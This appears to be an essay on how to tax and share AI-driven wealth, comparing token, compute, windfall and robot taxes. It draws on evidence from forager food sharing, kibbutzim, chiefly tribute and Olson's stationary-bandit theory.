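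Some of this machinery may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill and covers only final customers, because auditors can then check invoices and payments, as they do for any sales tax. They would need an accurate token count only if the tax were a fixed charge per token. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because a more efficient model might do the same job with half the operations, which would halve the tax revenue. But they overlook that their percentage surcharge would also raise half as much if the efficiency gain halved the price.

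Growiec and colleagues expect the base of a token tax to shrink because AI software's share of income eventually falls to zero in all three of their scenarios. They find that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because ownership of AI is so concentrated, but they rank it as the least effective policy in the long run.

Their ranking also puts taxes on capital above taxes on consumption, the reverse of Korinek and Lockwood's advice for stage 1. Growiec and colleagues assume that people will keep saving enough for capital to grow, so a tax on its owners looks better than one that everyone pays. Korinek and Lockwood allow for people saving less when the government taxes their returns. The case for taxing consumption gets stronger the more investment depends on after-tax returns.

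### Compute, robots, energy and windfall profits

A compute tax falls on hardware whether or not the hardware earns any rent. Suppose the tax is 5 per cent of a data centre's cost each year. A centre that costs 100 and earns 30 a year would have 25 left after the tax, far more than the 8 its investors need. A centre that costs the same but earns 10 would have only 5 left, so nobody would build it.

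*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which would have to pay such taxes, but the argument follows from standard theory. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes the same comparison and adds that nobody knows enough about a fully automated economy to redesign the tax system for it now. It also objects to treating computing as a vice, like smoking, when the same chips help develop medicines and translate languages.

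The comparison with steel is less convincing for chipmakers. If a chipmaker has little competition, much of its profit may be rent. A tax on that profit would not make data centres more expensive, because the chipmaker's most profitable price would be the same with or without the tax.

A windfall-profit tax targets rent by taxing only returns above a threshold. If it took half of any return above 20 per cent, the centre that earns 30 would owe 5 and the one that earns 10 would owe nothing. The risk of failure limits how high the rate can go. If investors must finance three centres to get one that earns 30, and the other two earn nothing, their average return is 10. The tax reduces it to 8.3, which is still enough for them to invest. At a rate of 80 per cent, the average would drop to 7.3 and they would stop investing. A cash-flow tax solves this problem because the government shares the losses.

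Robot taxes, like AI taxes, differ in what they fall on. A yearly charge on owning a robot falls on capital, but a charge on having a robot clean someone's home falls on consumption.

An energy tax encourages efficiency and is easy to collect, because meters already record how much electricity a data centre uses. But like a compute tax, it makes a business input more expensive, and it raises less revenue per token as chips become more efficient. Growiec and colleagues also note that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today, which limits how much a tax on their rents could raise.

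| Tax | What it falls on | When it fits, on Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax on final customers | Consumption | Stage 1 |
| Token tax that includes businesses | A business input | Not as a way to raise revenue in stage 1 |
| Tax on robot services to households | Consumption | Stage 1 |
| Compute tax or robot ownership tax | Capital, including its normal return | Mainly stage 2 |
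| Energy tax | A business input | Any time, if the rate reflects pollution or other harm |
| Windfall-profit tax | Rent, if the threshold is high enough | Any time |

### Leaving every group better off

Korinek and Lockwood designed their scheme for a world with little work left. Jackson and Kanik study the transition, when AI cuts some wages and raises others, and look for taxes that leave nobody worse off than before. Such taxes exist in their model because total output grows, so the winners gain more than the losers lose.

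The table applies their formulas to a simple case in which AI companies compete. Half of the workers do jobs that AI can do, and the other half are engineers who can either build AI or produce other goods. Wages start at 100 for both groups. The engineers pay the tax, and the other workers receive the money.

| AI's productivity (1 = when companies first adopt it) | Wage of workers AI can replace | Engineers' wage | Tax that restores the other workers' pay to 100 | Tax that gives both groups equal pay |
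|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

If the government only wants to protect workers from losses, the tax rate rises to a peak of 25 per cent and then falls, because each worker can lose at most 100 while the engineers' pay keeps growing. If the government wants everyone to gain equally, the rate must keep rising as the wage gap widens.

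If one company controls AI, its higher price slows these changes. At a productivity of 4, workers who compete with AI would earn about 69 and engineers about 144. The company would make a profit of roughly 24 for each competing worker, but restoring that worker's pay would take 31. Even a 100 per cent tax on the company's profit would not cover this until AI was about 5.9 times as productive as when companies first adopted it. Until then, the government would also have to tax the engineers. This is a problem for any plan that relies only on AI companies' profits, because workers may lose income well before those profits are large enough to compensate them.

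Jackson and Kanik find that workers do best if the government removes the monopoly's power, either by capping its price or by taxing away all its profit. The price cap is more convincing, because a company that keeps none of its profit has no reason to produce any particular amount, and they assume it would produce as much as competing companies would. In the monopoly case, they also test only whether workers are better off, and require only that the company's owners not make a loss.

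Jackson and Kanik's model assumes that people work just as much when the government taxes their wages, which makes taxing engineers look harmless. It also leaves out the owners of hardware. Jackson and Kanik say the tax could fall on chips, energy or land as well as on engineers, but a tax on chips would discourage investment, which their tax on wages does not.

### Taxes meant to change behaviour

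So far the aim has been to raise money while changing behaviour as little as possible. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: redistribution, discouraging activities that harm others, and paying for the regulation of AI. Only redistribution closely fits the earlier aim.

Their clearest example of harm is higher electricity bills. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect their bills to rise by $27, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities also build capacity for data centres, and other customers can end up paying for it if the data centres use less than expected. A tax on electricity use would encourage efficient models, and a tax on reserved capacity would encourage companies to forecast their needs accurately. Ohio has dealt with the problem of unused capacity through its electricity rates, which require large data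 centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their reserved capacity for up to 12 years.

A tax that corrects harm works by reducing the activity it taxes, which makes it an unreliable way to fund a dividend. If a tax on data centres' electricity use led them to halve that use, its revenue would also halve.

A very small tax would pay for AI regulation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing and standards body, was due to receive up to $10 million in 2026. If Nvidia's revenue continued at its latest rate, a 0.01 per cent levy on it would raise more than four times that amount.

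Faivre and Cen also suggest taxing companies' use of AI, because that is where AI replaces workers. They cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that a company laying people off ignores the sales other companies lose when those people stop spending.

Korinek and Stiglitz make a related case for steering invention. A company that decides what to invent ignores the effect on wages elsewhere in the economy. Taxing technologies that replace workers, and encouraging those that make workers more productive, could therefore raise wages before the government redistributes anything. In the translation example, the tax on AI processing wasted 4 but created more work for people. If giving those people the same income through taxes and payments would reduce output by more than 4, the tax on AI processing would be the better choice. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument for the early transition, but it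 no longer holds once human labour is worth so little that no invention can make it valuable again.

In most models, the best tax on robots is low or temporary. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) puts the best US rate at between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) favours taxing robots only until the present generation of routine workers, who can no longer switch occupation, retires. After that, the best rate is zero, because younger people will have trained for other jobs. These results apply to machines that replace only some kinds of work. If AI could do every job, younger people would have no other jobs to train for.

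### What lawmakers have proposed and enacted

US states' AI taxes so far concern data centres. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to their tax breaks for data centres. South Korea's "robot tax" was a change to a tax credit for companies that invest in automation, rather than a charge on robots.

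The federal plans are still proposals. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (June 2026) described ideas ranging from token taxes to an excise tax on data centres' energy, and named Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading advocate of taxing the industry. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reported on a later bill that would put an excise tax on tokens and spend the money on building homes and infrastructure and caring for children and the elderly.

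Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, financed by taxes on technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and measures to reduce environmental damage, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Sanders's levy on shares would also be a tax under his bill, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026).

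Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would license AI companies and separate them from the big technology platforms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If that led to more competition, companies would earn less rent in the first place, and a windfall-profit tax would collect less.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen think this makes an AI tax more likely to pass than many other ways of regulating AI.

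## Sharing and pooling in small societies

A state can force companies to pay a tax, but a company will keep a pledge only as long as it has reason to. Anthropologists have studied people who share food and wealth without a state forcing them to, and economists have studied communes whose members are free to leave. These communities are tiny compared with a national economy, but they offer direct evidence of why people contribute and when they stop.

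### Gifts, pools and markets

The economic historian Karl Polanyi distinguished three ways in which goods move through a society. In reciprocity, people or groups give to each other in turn, as when one fishing family gives another a fish today and gets one back next week. In redistribution, goods go to a centre, which hands them out again, as when ten families put their catch in one pile and someone divides it. In market exchange, buyers and sellers trade at a price, as when a family sells its fish.

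*Stone Age Economics* (Sahlins, 1972) uses "pooling" as another word for redistribution and contrasts it with reciprocity. Pooling happens within a group that has a centre where goods are collected and a boundary around the people who share them, while reciprocity happens between two parties who keep separate interests, however friendly they are. The two overlap, since each family in a pool gives to the centre and receives from it, and Sahlins calls pooling a system of reciprocities. The distinction still matters for AI. A tax that pays for services the taxpayers use is pooling, but when a company pledges money to strangers, the two sides may belong to no common group, and the money moves in one direction.

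Sahlins also distinguishes three kinds of reciprocity by how long a one-way flow can continue. In "generalized" reciprocity, close relatives help one another without keeping accounts, and someone who can never repay may go on receiving for years. In "balanced" reciprocity, trading partners expect something of similar value within a limited time, and the relationship suffers if it doesn't come. In "negative" reciprocity, people try to get something for nothing by haggling, cheating or stealing.

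The French sociologist Marcel Mauss explained in *The Gift* (1925) how a present can be both free and owed. He described obligations to give, to accept and to repay. No court enforces them, and the giver decides what to give and when. But someone who refuses a gift, or never returns one, rejects the relationship. A dinner guest who tries to pay for the meal insults the host, and one who never returns the invitation eventually stops being invited. In its account of Mauss, *Exchange and social distance* describes gifts as an ancient form of credit and explains that a gift can even be hostile, because it puts the recipient under an obligation.

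### Why foragers share food

Hunter-gatherers often give away much of what they bring home, including to unrelated families. The most obvious reason is insurance against bad luck. A hunter who makes a kill on one day in four comes home with nothing on 75 per cent of days. If ten such hunters share, and their luck is independent, all of them fail on only about 6 per cent of days.

People share erratic foods more widely than steady ones, as we would expect if sharing serves as insurance. Among the Hiwi of Venezuela, for example, foods that came in large, unpredictable amounts went to more families than small, reliable ones. But *To give and to give not* (Gurven 2004) points out that almost any form of sharing evens out luck. The benefit to the group therefore doesn't explain why a particular hunter hands over his meat. Researchers have proposed several reasons besides the wish to help relatives.

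| Explanation | Who should receive food | What the giver gains | What should happen to people who never give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment in kind | Families that have given before or will give later | Food at another time | Others stop giving to them |
| Tolerated theft | Whoever is hungriest, unless others are stronger | Avoids a fight over food of little further use | They still get food |
| Demand sharing | Whoever asks | Avoids a quarrel or a name for meanness | They still get food if they ask |
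| Display | As many people as possible | Prestige, allies or sexual partners | They still get food but win no prestige |

The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones used the term "tolerated theft" for letting others take food that is not worth guarding. Suppose a hunter has 20 kilograms of meat and his family can eat 5 before the rest spoils. The other 15 are worth little to him and a great deal to his hungry neighbours. If guarding the meat would be more trouble than it is worth to him, he lets them take it. In what Nicolas Peterson called "demand sharing", people get food by making requests that are hard to refuse, rather than by threatening a fight. People who face such requests have a reason to hide food or eat it before they get home. A missionary's account describes Lengua men in Paraguay gorging on ostrich eggs and bringing only a few back to camp.

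### What the measurements found

Kaplan and Hill (1985), in *Food Sharing Among Ache Foragers*, tested five explanations for why the Ache of Paraguay share food: help to relatives, tolerated theft, repayment over time, cooperation in getting food, and conservation of resources. For meat and honey, which the Ache shared most, the results fitted both tolerated theft and repayment over time, with some qualifications. Repayment did not balance completely, because some foragers produced more than others year after year.

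The Ache became a famous example of generosity, but the evidence comes from foraging trips, which may exaggerate how generous they are. Gurven and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Foragers Share*, found that the groups on these trips did not represent the wider population, because people who already shared with each other at the reservation were more likely to go foraging together.

Gurven compared 45 societies of foragers and small-scale farmers. For eight of them, researchers had measured whether families gave more to the families that gave more to them. A correlation of 1 would mean giving and receiving matched perfectly, and 0 would mean no connection.

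| Group | All food | Meat only |
|---|---|---|
| Ache, on forest trips | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Ache, at a settlement | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Hiwi (Venezuela) | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Yanomamo (Amazon), four samples | 0.16 to 0.50 | not measured |
| Pilaga (Argentina) | 0.42 | not measured |
| Aka (Central Africa) | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | not measured | 0.46 |
| Meriam (Torres Strait) | 0.14 | 0.01 (turtle) |
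| Dolgan and Nganasan (Siberia) | 0.65 | not measured |

These correlations are too large to be chance, except for both Meriam figures and the one for Ache meat on forest trips. On Gurven's reading, a family that gives another 1 per cent of its food can expect only about 0.33 per cent of the other family's food in return. In computer simulations, tolerated theft alone could also produce a correlation, though it exceeded 0.2 only in small, highly structured groups. The lowest figures in the table are therefore weak evidence for repayment, but the highest are hard to explain without it. Adrian Jaeggi and Gurven also found reciprocity among monkeys and apes, according to UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Study the Genesis of Reciprocity in Food Sharing*.

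The tolerated theft explanation has two further problems. If hungry neighbours could take food, sharing should increase when food is scarce, but Batak families in the Philippines shared with fewer households before the harvest, when food was short. The second problem is that hunters in many places keep more than an equal share. At the settlements studied, each Hiwi family made up about 3 per cent of the village and each Ache family about 5 per cent, yet they kept at least 20 per cent of what they produced.

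Women's sharing is hard to explain as either tolerated theft or display. Ache and Hiwi women gave away about 55 per cent of the plant food they collected. A woman digging roots can stop when her family has enough, so she must gather the surplus on purpose. Men are usually said to show off to attract more sexual partners, but a woman has little to gain from doing so. Hawkes (1991) developed that account in *Showing off* to explain why Ache men, expecting favourable treatment from many companions, hunt animals that they will share widely.

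It is hardest to explain why the best producers share, because they often give more than they receive for long periods. *The Food Sharing Debate*, a case study from Siberia, cites a proposal to call such giving a transfer rather than an exchange. Some of the return may come in forms that a few weeks of weighing food would miss. Ache who had given away a larger proportion of their food were more likely to receive help when ill or injured. But nobody has measured whether the benefits of a good reputation outweigh what the best hunters give up.

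Some groups may keep track of work instead of food. On forest trips, an Ache man's daily catch did not depend on how many hours he hunted, so his neighbours could not judge his effort by the meat he brought back. Gurven suggests that people in such groups earn a share by working, however much they catch. Ache men spent 17 per cent of their foraging time, and women 11 per cent, on tasks such as cutting trails, which helped others find food but reduced how much they found themselves.

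He concludes that repayment, broadly understood, remains the leading explanation for most sharing and that other researchers have overstated the role of tolerated theft. Tolerated theft still seems to explain the sharing of a few foods, such as Meriam turtle meat, and display may explain some of what men hunt. Sharing with the whole band, including people who did not join the hunt, appears fairly rare and mostly confined to groups of fewer than 40 or 50 people.

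### Is giving under pressure voluntary?

People who don't share can face harsh punishment. In one story that Gurven retells, Ona men in Tierra del Fuego taunted a hunter with bird calls for years because he had not shared a small bird. Among the Gunwinggu of northern Australia, two groups of families gave less food to a third that they thought was not producing enough, until it worked harder and shared more. In an early report from Paraguay, a group of Ache men killed a hunter who had grown fat while his wife stayed thin.

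Pressure to share can also be gentle. Sahlins quotes a description of a Kalahari forager who owns a good knife and hears his companions murmuring about it. Soon someone asks for the knife, and he gives it away.

Other groups put up with people who contribute little. The Batek of Malaysia said they had not expelled one lazy man "because he is a Batek". Pregnant Ache and Hadza women work less and others feed them, which suggests that people distinguish between those who can't work and those who won't. These are anecdotes, and nobody has systematically studied how groups punish people who share too little, so we don't know how often pressure determines whether people share.

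Whether sharing is voluntary depends on what happens to people who refuse. A family that gives nothing and receives nothing loses only the benefits of sharing, so its choice is free. A hunter who refuses and is ridiculed by his neighbours for years is also being punished, and many people would give just to avoid that. Someone who shares because hoarders risk death isn't giving voluntarily at all. All three kinds of sharing can exist without a government, so the absence of a tax collector does not prove that people give freely.

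### Generosity that earns rank

The potlatch was a ceremony among the peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America in which a chief feasted his guests and gave away large quantities of goods. The guests witnessed his claim to a title or rank, and he could expect them to hold a potlatch in return. Gurven considers potlatches one of the clearer cases of giving as display, because they were infrequent, expensive and public.

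A potlatch combined pooling with reciprocity. In Sahlins's account of the Nootka, a chief collected goods from his own house group by right of his office and gave them to other groups, whose leaders did the same. The goods his followers pooled became gifts that rival chiefs had to match. A chief who declined to give risked his own standing and that of his house, so his gifts were hardly voluntary. His followers' contributions were even less so, because they owed him goods by custom, and contributions begin to resemble tribute when an office carries the right to collect them.

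A big-man in Melanesia, the region of islands north-east of Australia, had no such office. In Siuai, on the island of Bougainville, a man became a leader by giving feasts and favours until enough people were in his debt. He then used their goods and labour to give still larger gifts. Carrier (2021) writes that exchange was so central to life in Melanesia that anthropologists working in the New Guinea Highlands came to see it as the basis of social order there.

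The big-man began giving voluntarily, since nobody was born with a duty to give. His followers were less free once they had accepted his help, because they owed him a return. But his power lasted only as long as he kept giving, and the arrangement ended when he died.

Both cases show that rich people will give away a great deal when generosity brings them rank. But such giving is a poor model for a public fund because leaders gave when it suited them, to people whose support or respect they wanted, and recipients took on debts along with the goods. Larks had a similar worry about chief executives choosing where a windfall goes. Larks preferred equal payments, but these would remove some of the reward for conspicuous giving.

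### The kibbutz: sharing everything when members can leave

For most of the twentieth century, Israeli communities called kibbutzim pooled all their members' income and shared it equally. Young socialist immigrants founded the first in 1910, and by 1995 there were 268 with about 120,000 members. Braude (2019), reviewing Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, remarks that the kibbutzim's later decline seems inevitable to many economists. It is more surprising that equal sharing lasted so long, since members could leave at any time.

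Standard economic theory gives two reasons to expect equal sharing on a kibbutz to fail. Productive members can earn more elsewhere, and members who receive the same income however hard they work have little reason to make an effort. Abramitzky (2007) argues in *The Limits of Equality* that social pressure largely solved the second problem. Members worked, ate and raised their children together, so everyone could see who shirked. A veteran of the first kibbutz recalled that nobody said a word to one shirker, but the atmosphere at dinner was so cold that he left the next morning. Israeli censuses from 1961 to 1995 show that kibbutz members worked longer hours than people in cities, though hours are a poor measure of the quality of their work.

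Shared property helped keep successful members from leaving the kibbutz. Members owned nothing individually, not even their homes, and those who left could not take a share of the kibbutz's assets. Abramitzky describes the result as a form of insurance. People joined when they were young and could not know how much they would be able to earn, and those who became successful had a reason to stay because they would lose the shared assets if they left.

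His model makes the role of wealth precise. Suppose half the members turn out to be able to earn 150 and the other half 50, wherever they live. Shared assets provide another 60 for each member. An equal share is then 160, so even the high earners do better by staying. If the kibbutz loses money and the assets provide only 30 each, an equal share falls to 130 and the high earners leave for 150. To keep them, the kibbutz must pay them 150, which leaves 110 for everyone else. In general, equal sharing survives if

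K ≥ (H − L)/2

where K is what the assets provide per member, H is what high earners can make outside and L is what low earners can make. A wider gap in earnings therefore requires a richer pool.

Census records show that more than 20 per cent of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, when all kibbutzim still shared equally. Members with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. Members in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and those in low-skilled jobs were over 9 points less likely. Members who moved to the city earned more than similar people who had always lived there. The kibbutzim also had to screen newcomers, because equal sharing attracted people who earned less than average.

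A financial crisis then made it possible to test how much wealth mattered. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while high inflation was eroding their debts. In 1985 the government's programme to stop inflation linked loans to prices and pushed up interest rates, which left some kibbutzim with huge debts. Others escaped, largely because of when they had borrowed. Kibbutzim had previously guaranteed one another's debts, but new regulations ended this and left each one to rely on its own wealth.

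Kibbutzim that stayed richer lost fewer members and continued to share more equally. Abramitzky estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in wealth, a fairly typical difference between kibbutzim, raised the chance of keeping full equal sharing from about 14 to 26 per cent. By 2004 only about 15 per cent of kibbutzim still shared everything equally. Most had adopted a "safety net" system, in which members kept part of their earnings and shared the rest.

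Ideology also mattered, but apparently less than wealth. Kibbutzim from the more socialist of the two main movements, and those where more people voted for socialist parties, kept more equality. Wealth alone accounted for 14 per cent of the differences in equality, ideology alone for 6 per cent and the two together for 17 per cent, leaving most of the variation unexplained. Votes and membership of a movement are crude measures of conviction, so the comparison probably understates the role of ideology. The evidence on wealth is stronger because luck did much to determine which kibbutzim suffered in the crisis, although better-managed kibbutzim may have both avoided debt and kept their members happier.

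The number of members in a kibbutz made no difference to its equality. Abramitzky thinks that even the largest kibbutzim, with about 1,000 people, were small enough for social pressure to work. His result therefore cannot show whether equal sharing would survive among millions of strangers.

### When pooling lasts without force

Pools have lasted without force where members could see who contributed and could not predict who would need help. Members also had something valuable to lose if they left or stopped contributing, and the group could keep out people who only wanted to take. Finally, the pool had to be rich enough to satisfy its most productive members.

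The lessons of the kibbutz extend to governments setting taxes and welfare policy, according to Stanford Magazine. Applying these conditions to AI companies and a national public is an inference that nobody has tested.

A handful of AI companies would meet the first two conditions fairly well. They watch one another closely and none can be certain of winning, so they might agree to share a future windfall, as the companies do in Bova and colleagues' model. But a company far ahead of its rivals would have the most to gain by leaving, like the most productive member of a kibbutz.

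These companies would have much less reason to pay into a pool shared with a national public. A company earning trillions would not expect to need the public's help later. If it refused to pay, it would lose no shared property, since it would already have its models and chips. A government could shut it out of the country's markets or cut off its electricity, but that would be forcing it to pay. A public fund could come closer to the kibbutz arrangement by owning power plants or data centres and renting them only to companies that contributed. This would work until the companies could build enough of their own.

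Citizens meet more of the conditions among themselves. Few know whose job AI will take first, and moving abroad is costly, so they have good reason to insure one another while most still earn wages. But under full automation, they would have little to pool unless they already owned some of the capital.

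## How payment to a ruler became compulsory

A company that gains nothing from a common pool will probably pay into it only if someone can force it to. People have made compulsory payments to chiefs, kings and warlords for thousands of years, usually in crops, goods or labour. Some researchers think these payments began when rulers provided something useful that people were willing to pay for. Others think they began when armed men demanded payment from people who could not refuse.

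### Tribute, taxes, fees and gifts

Tribute is a payment that people make to a ruler under threat or obligation, with no agreed service in return. A tax is also compulsory, but a government charges it under general rules and has at least a declared duty to spend it on public purposes. A fee pays for a particular service, and people who don't use it owe nothing. A gift is voluntary, and people who refuse to give one may lose a friend but not their property.

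The fish a coastal village gives its ruler are tribute if his men would burn the boats of anyone who refused. They are a tax if the law requires one fish in twenty from every village and the proceeds fund lighthouses. They are a fee if he collects them only from boats that use his harbour, and a gift if the villagers bring whatever they like to his daughter's wedding.

A payment can be compulsory even when it is called a gift. *Chiefs, Chieftaincies, Chiefdoms, and Chiefly Confederacies*, by the archaeologist Timothy Earle (2011), describes how a ruling chief in Hawaii toured his island each year in the role of the god Lono. Each community presented its goods as gifts to the god, but if the goods looked inadequate, the chief's warriors could ransack the community and take what he expected. Some Hawaiians may have given gladly, since they believed that the ceremony kept the soil fertile, but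 the gifts were still tribute because nobody could safely refuse.

Protection money is harder to classify. A gang that charges shopkeepers for not smashing their windows is collecting tribute. If it also keeps other gangs away, the shopkeepers get a real service, although they never agreed to buy it and have no say in the price.

### The dispute over chiefdoms

The anthropologist Elman Service offered a peaceful explanation in *Primitive Social Organization* (1962). He defined chiefdoms as societies in which a chief moves goods between communities that specialise in different products. Fishing villages would send him fish, farming villages would send him crops, and each would get back what it lacked. On this account, chiefs pooled goods across a whole region, and people first paid them for a service they needed.

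Hawaii was a good place to test the idea. Its chiefdoms were among the largest in Polynesia, with 40,000 to 100,000 people each, according to Arbuthnot's *Explaining the Evolution of Regional Centralization in the Hawaiian Chiefdom*. Earle (2011) recalls in *Redistribution and the Political Economy* that he went there with Sahlins in 1971 as a graduate student. On Kaua'i, he examined irrigation systems and farmers' testimony from when Hawaii introduced private landownership around 1850.

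A community on Kaua'i typically occupied a valley that ran about 10 kilometres from the mountains to the sea. In one such valley, Waioli, land records show 13 house lots along a kilometre of beach and 6 more inland, with perhaps 100 residents, according to Earle in *Case Study*. Residents could reach fields, fishing grounds and wild foods within their own territory, so households had no need to specialise and a chief had little reason to move food between communities.

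Farmers did not need a chief to run their irrigation either, although Karl Wittfogel had argued that states arose to manage large waterworks. Nearly all the systems covered less than 10 hectares and served a handful of neighbours, who could maintain the rock dams and short ditches themselves (Earle, 2012, *Taro Irrigation and Primary State Formation in Hawai‘i*). After the land reform, they maintained them without the chiefs' managers.

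Commoners received land to feed themselves in return for working on the chief's plots and handing over goods. Chiefs used what they collected to support warriors and priests and to build temples and more irrigation. Arbuthnot adds that chiefs shared the annual tribute among themselves and rarely returned any of it to the people who produced it.

These findings refute Service's explanation for Hawaii, but they do not show that chiefs gave nothing back. Arbuthnot notes that people expected chiefs to feed them from storehouses during shortages and to protect them from raids. The land records date from about seventy years after Captain Cook's arrival, long after the first chiefs, so they are better evidence of how a mature system worked than of why people first accepted it. Earle thinks that early chiefs managed religious life in their communities, and that some time after 1400 conquering chiefs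 began to seize farmland that commoners had already improved.

On Maui and the island of Hawai'i, good fishing and good farmland could be far apart. Some people there specialised, but extended families exchanged the food among themselves. In the Trobriand Islands, near New Guinea, chiefs did distribute goods. They owned the canoes that brought in shell valuables, which their supporters needed for marriage payments. Earle sees this as a way for the chiefs to control their followers.

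### Why a robber might settle down and govern

In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, used this puzzle to explain how self-interest could turn a robber into a government. He called a robber who settles down a "stationary bandit". The argument has five steps:

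1. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit would take whatever he left. People who expect to lose everything produce very little, so there is soon little to steal.
2. A bandit who seizes a territory and keeps his rivals out can collect again next year. He now has a reason to care about next year's harvest.
3. He takes a regular fraction of what people produce. Because they can count on keeping the rest, they work harder and save more.
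4. He stops other people from robbing or killing his subjects, since every victim is someone who pays him.
5. He pays for order, irrigation and other public goods as long as they bring in more revenue than they cost.

The table shows why the ruler does not take everything. It assumes that people in a peaceful territory would produce 160 without tax, and that output falls by 1.6 for each percentage point of tax.

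| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler chooses 50 per cent, because a higher rate would reduce output so much that he would collect less. People keep 40, far less than the 160 they could have had but more than roving bandits would leave them.

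The ruler's interest in public goods is limited in the same way. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, he receives half of any increase in output. He will pay 10 for a canal that raises output by 30, because he collects 15 in tax. He won't pay 10 for a road that raises output by 15, because he would collect only 7.5, even though the territory as a whole would gain.

Olson compares the ruler with an equally selfish majority that controls the government and also earns its own income. Suppose the majority earns a third of all income and spends the tax revenue on itself. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, it would receive 40 in tax and keep 13 of its earnings, for a total of 53. At 25 per cent, it would receive 30 in tax and keep 30 of its earnings, for a total of 60, so it prefers the lower rate.

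The stationary bandit behaves this well only if he expects to stay. Suppose a herd is worth 100 and earns its owner 20 a year, of which the ruler takes 10. A ruler who expects to lose power within a year gains more by seizing the herd. Any ruler can promise never to do this, but no court is strong enough to hold him to it. His subjects know that, so they may invest less even under a patient ruler.

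Olson accepts that people in small bands can keep the peace by agreement, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million people, someone who helps keep order bears the full burden of their effort but receives about a millionth of the gain. He argues that this is why nobody has ever found a large society that established order through agreement among its members.

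### People who cannot leave

In Olson's example, people respond to high taxes by producing less, but they might also move away. Carneiro's *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) argues that rulers could collect regular payments only where leaving was difficult, and compares the Amazon basin with the narrow valleys on the coast of Peru.

Farming villages in the Amazon often fought one another, but usually for revenge, prestige or captured women rather than land. Even in fairly crowded areas, the villages were 10 to 15 miles apart. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before. The victors had no effective way to stop it from leaving, so they rarely demanded tribute.

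Desert, mountains and the sea enclosed the Peruvian valleys. Once farmers had filled a valley, villages began to fight over land, and the losers had nowhere to go. The victors might let the losers stay if they paid tribute, which required them to grow more food than before. Successful villages became chiefdoms, and chiefdoms conquered one another until one ruler controlled the whole valley. Carneiro thinks states in Mexico, Egypt, Mesopotamia and the Indus Valley arose in much the same way.

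Carneiro admits that he inferred the Peruvian sequence from limited archaeological evidence. He also treats war as necessary but not sufficient, since people fought in many places where no state appeared. Olson's stationary bandit needs subjects who stay in one place too, and Carneiro's theory offers a reason they would stay, which Olson's leaves out.

People can lose a great deal by leaving, even when nothing blocks their way. Hawaiian farmers who abandoned their irrigated fields lost the work of generations, and Earle borrows the sociologist Michael Mann's description of such farmers as "caged". But archaeologists have found small irrigation systems in remote areas where some commoners apparently farmed without a chief overseeing them.

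### What makes a product easy to take

A ruler also needs something he can collect. Appropriability is how easily an outsider can see, measure and seize what someone produces. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue that the type of crop mattered more than the amount of food in making rulers and officials possible. The traditional theory holds that farming could support them because it produced more food than farmers needed.

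Farmers harvest cereals such as wheat and rice at a particular time of year and have to store them until the next harvest. A tax collector can arrive after the harvest, see how much there is and carry some of it a long way. Cassava, a root crop, is harder to tax because farmers can leave it in the ground and dig it up as they need it. It is also heavy with water and rots soon after harvest, so it would be almost useless to a distant ruler.

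Taxation can then create the surplus. Suppose 100 farmers each grow 10 sacks of grain and need all 10 to live. If a ruler takes some anyway, the population will shrink. With 80 farmers on the same land, each might grow 12 sacks, so the ruler could take 160 sacks a year without starving anyone else. Carneiro's Amazonian villages support this argument. They produced no surplus for themselves, but some tribes grew plenty of extra manioc (cassava) once Europeans wanted to buy it.

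Mayshar and colleagues tested the theory using data on more than 1,200 precolonial societies. Rulers might have forced people to grow cereals, which would make cereals a result of government instead of a cause. To account for this, the researchers used soil and climate data to calculate how much better each area suited cereals than roots and tubers. Growing cereals led to considerably more levels of political authority, while more productive land did not. Societies that relied on roots or tubers had about as little hierarchy as societies that did not farm.

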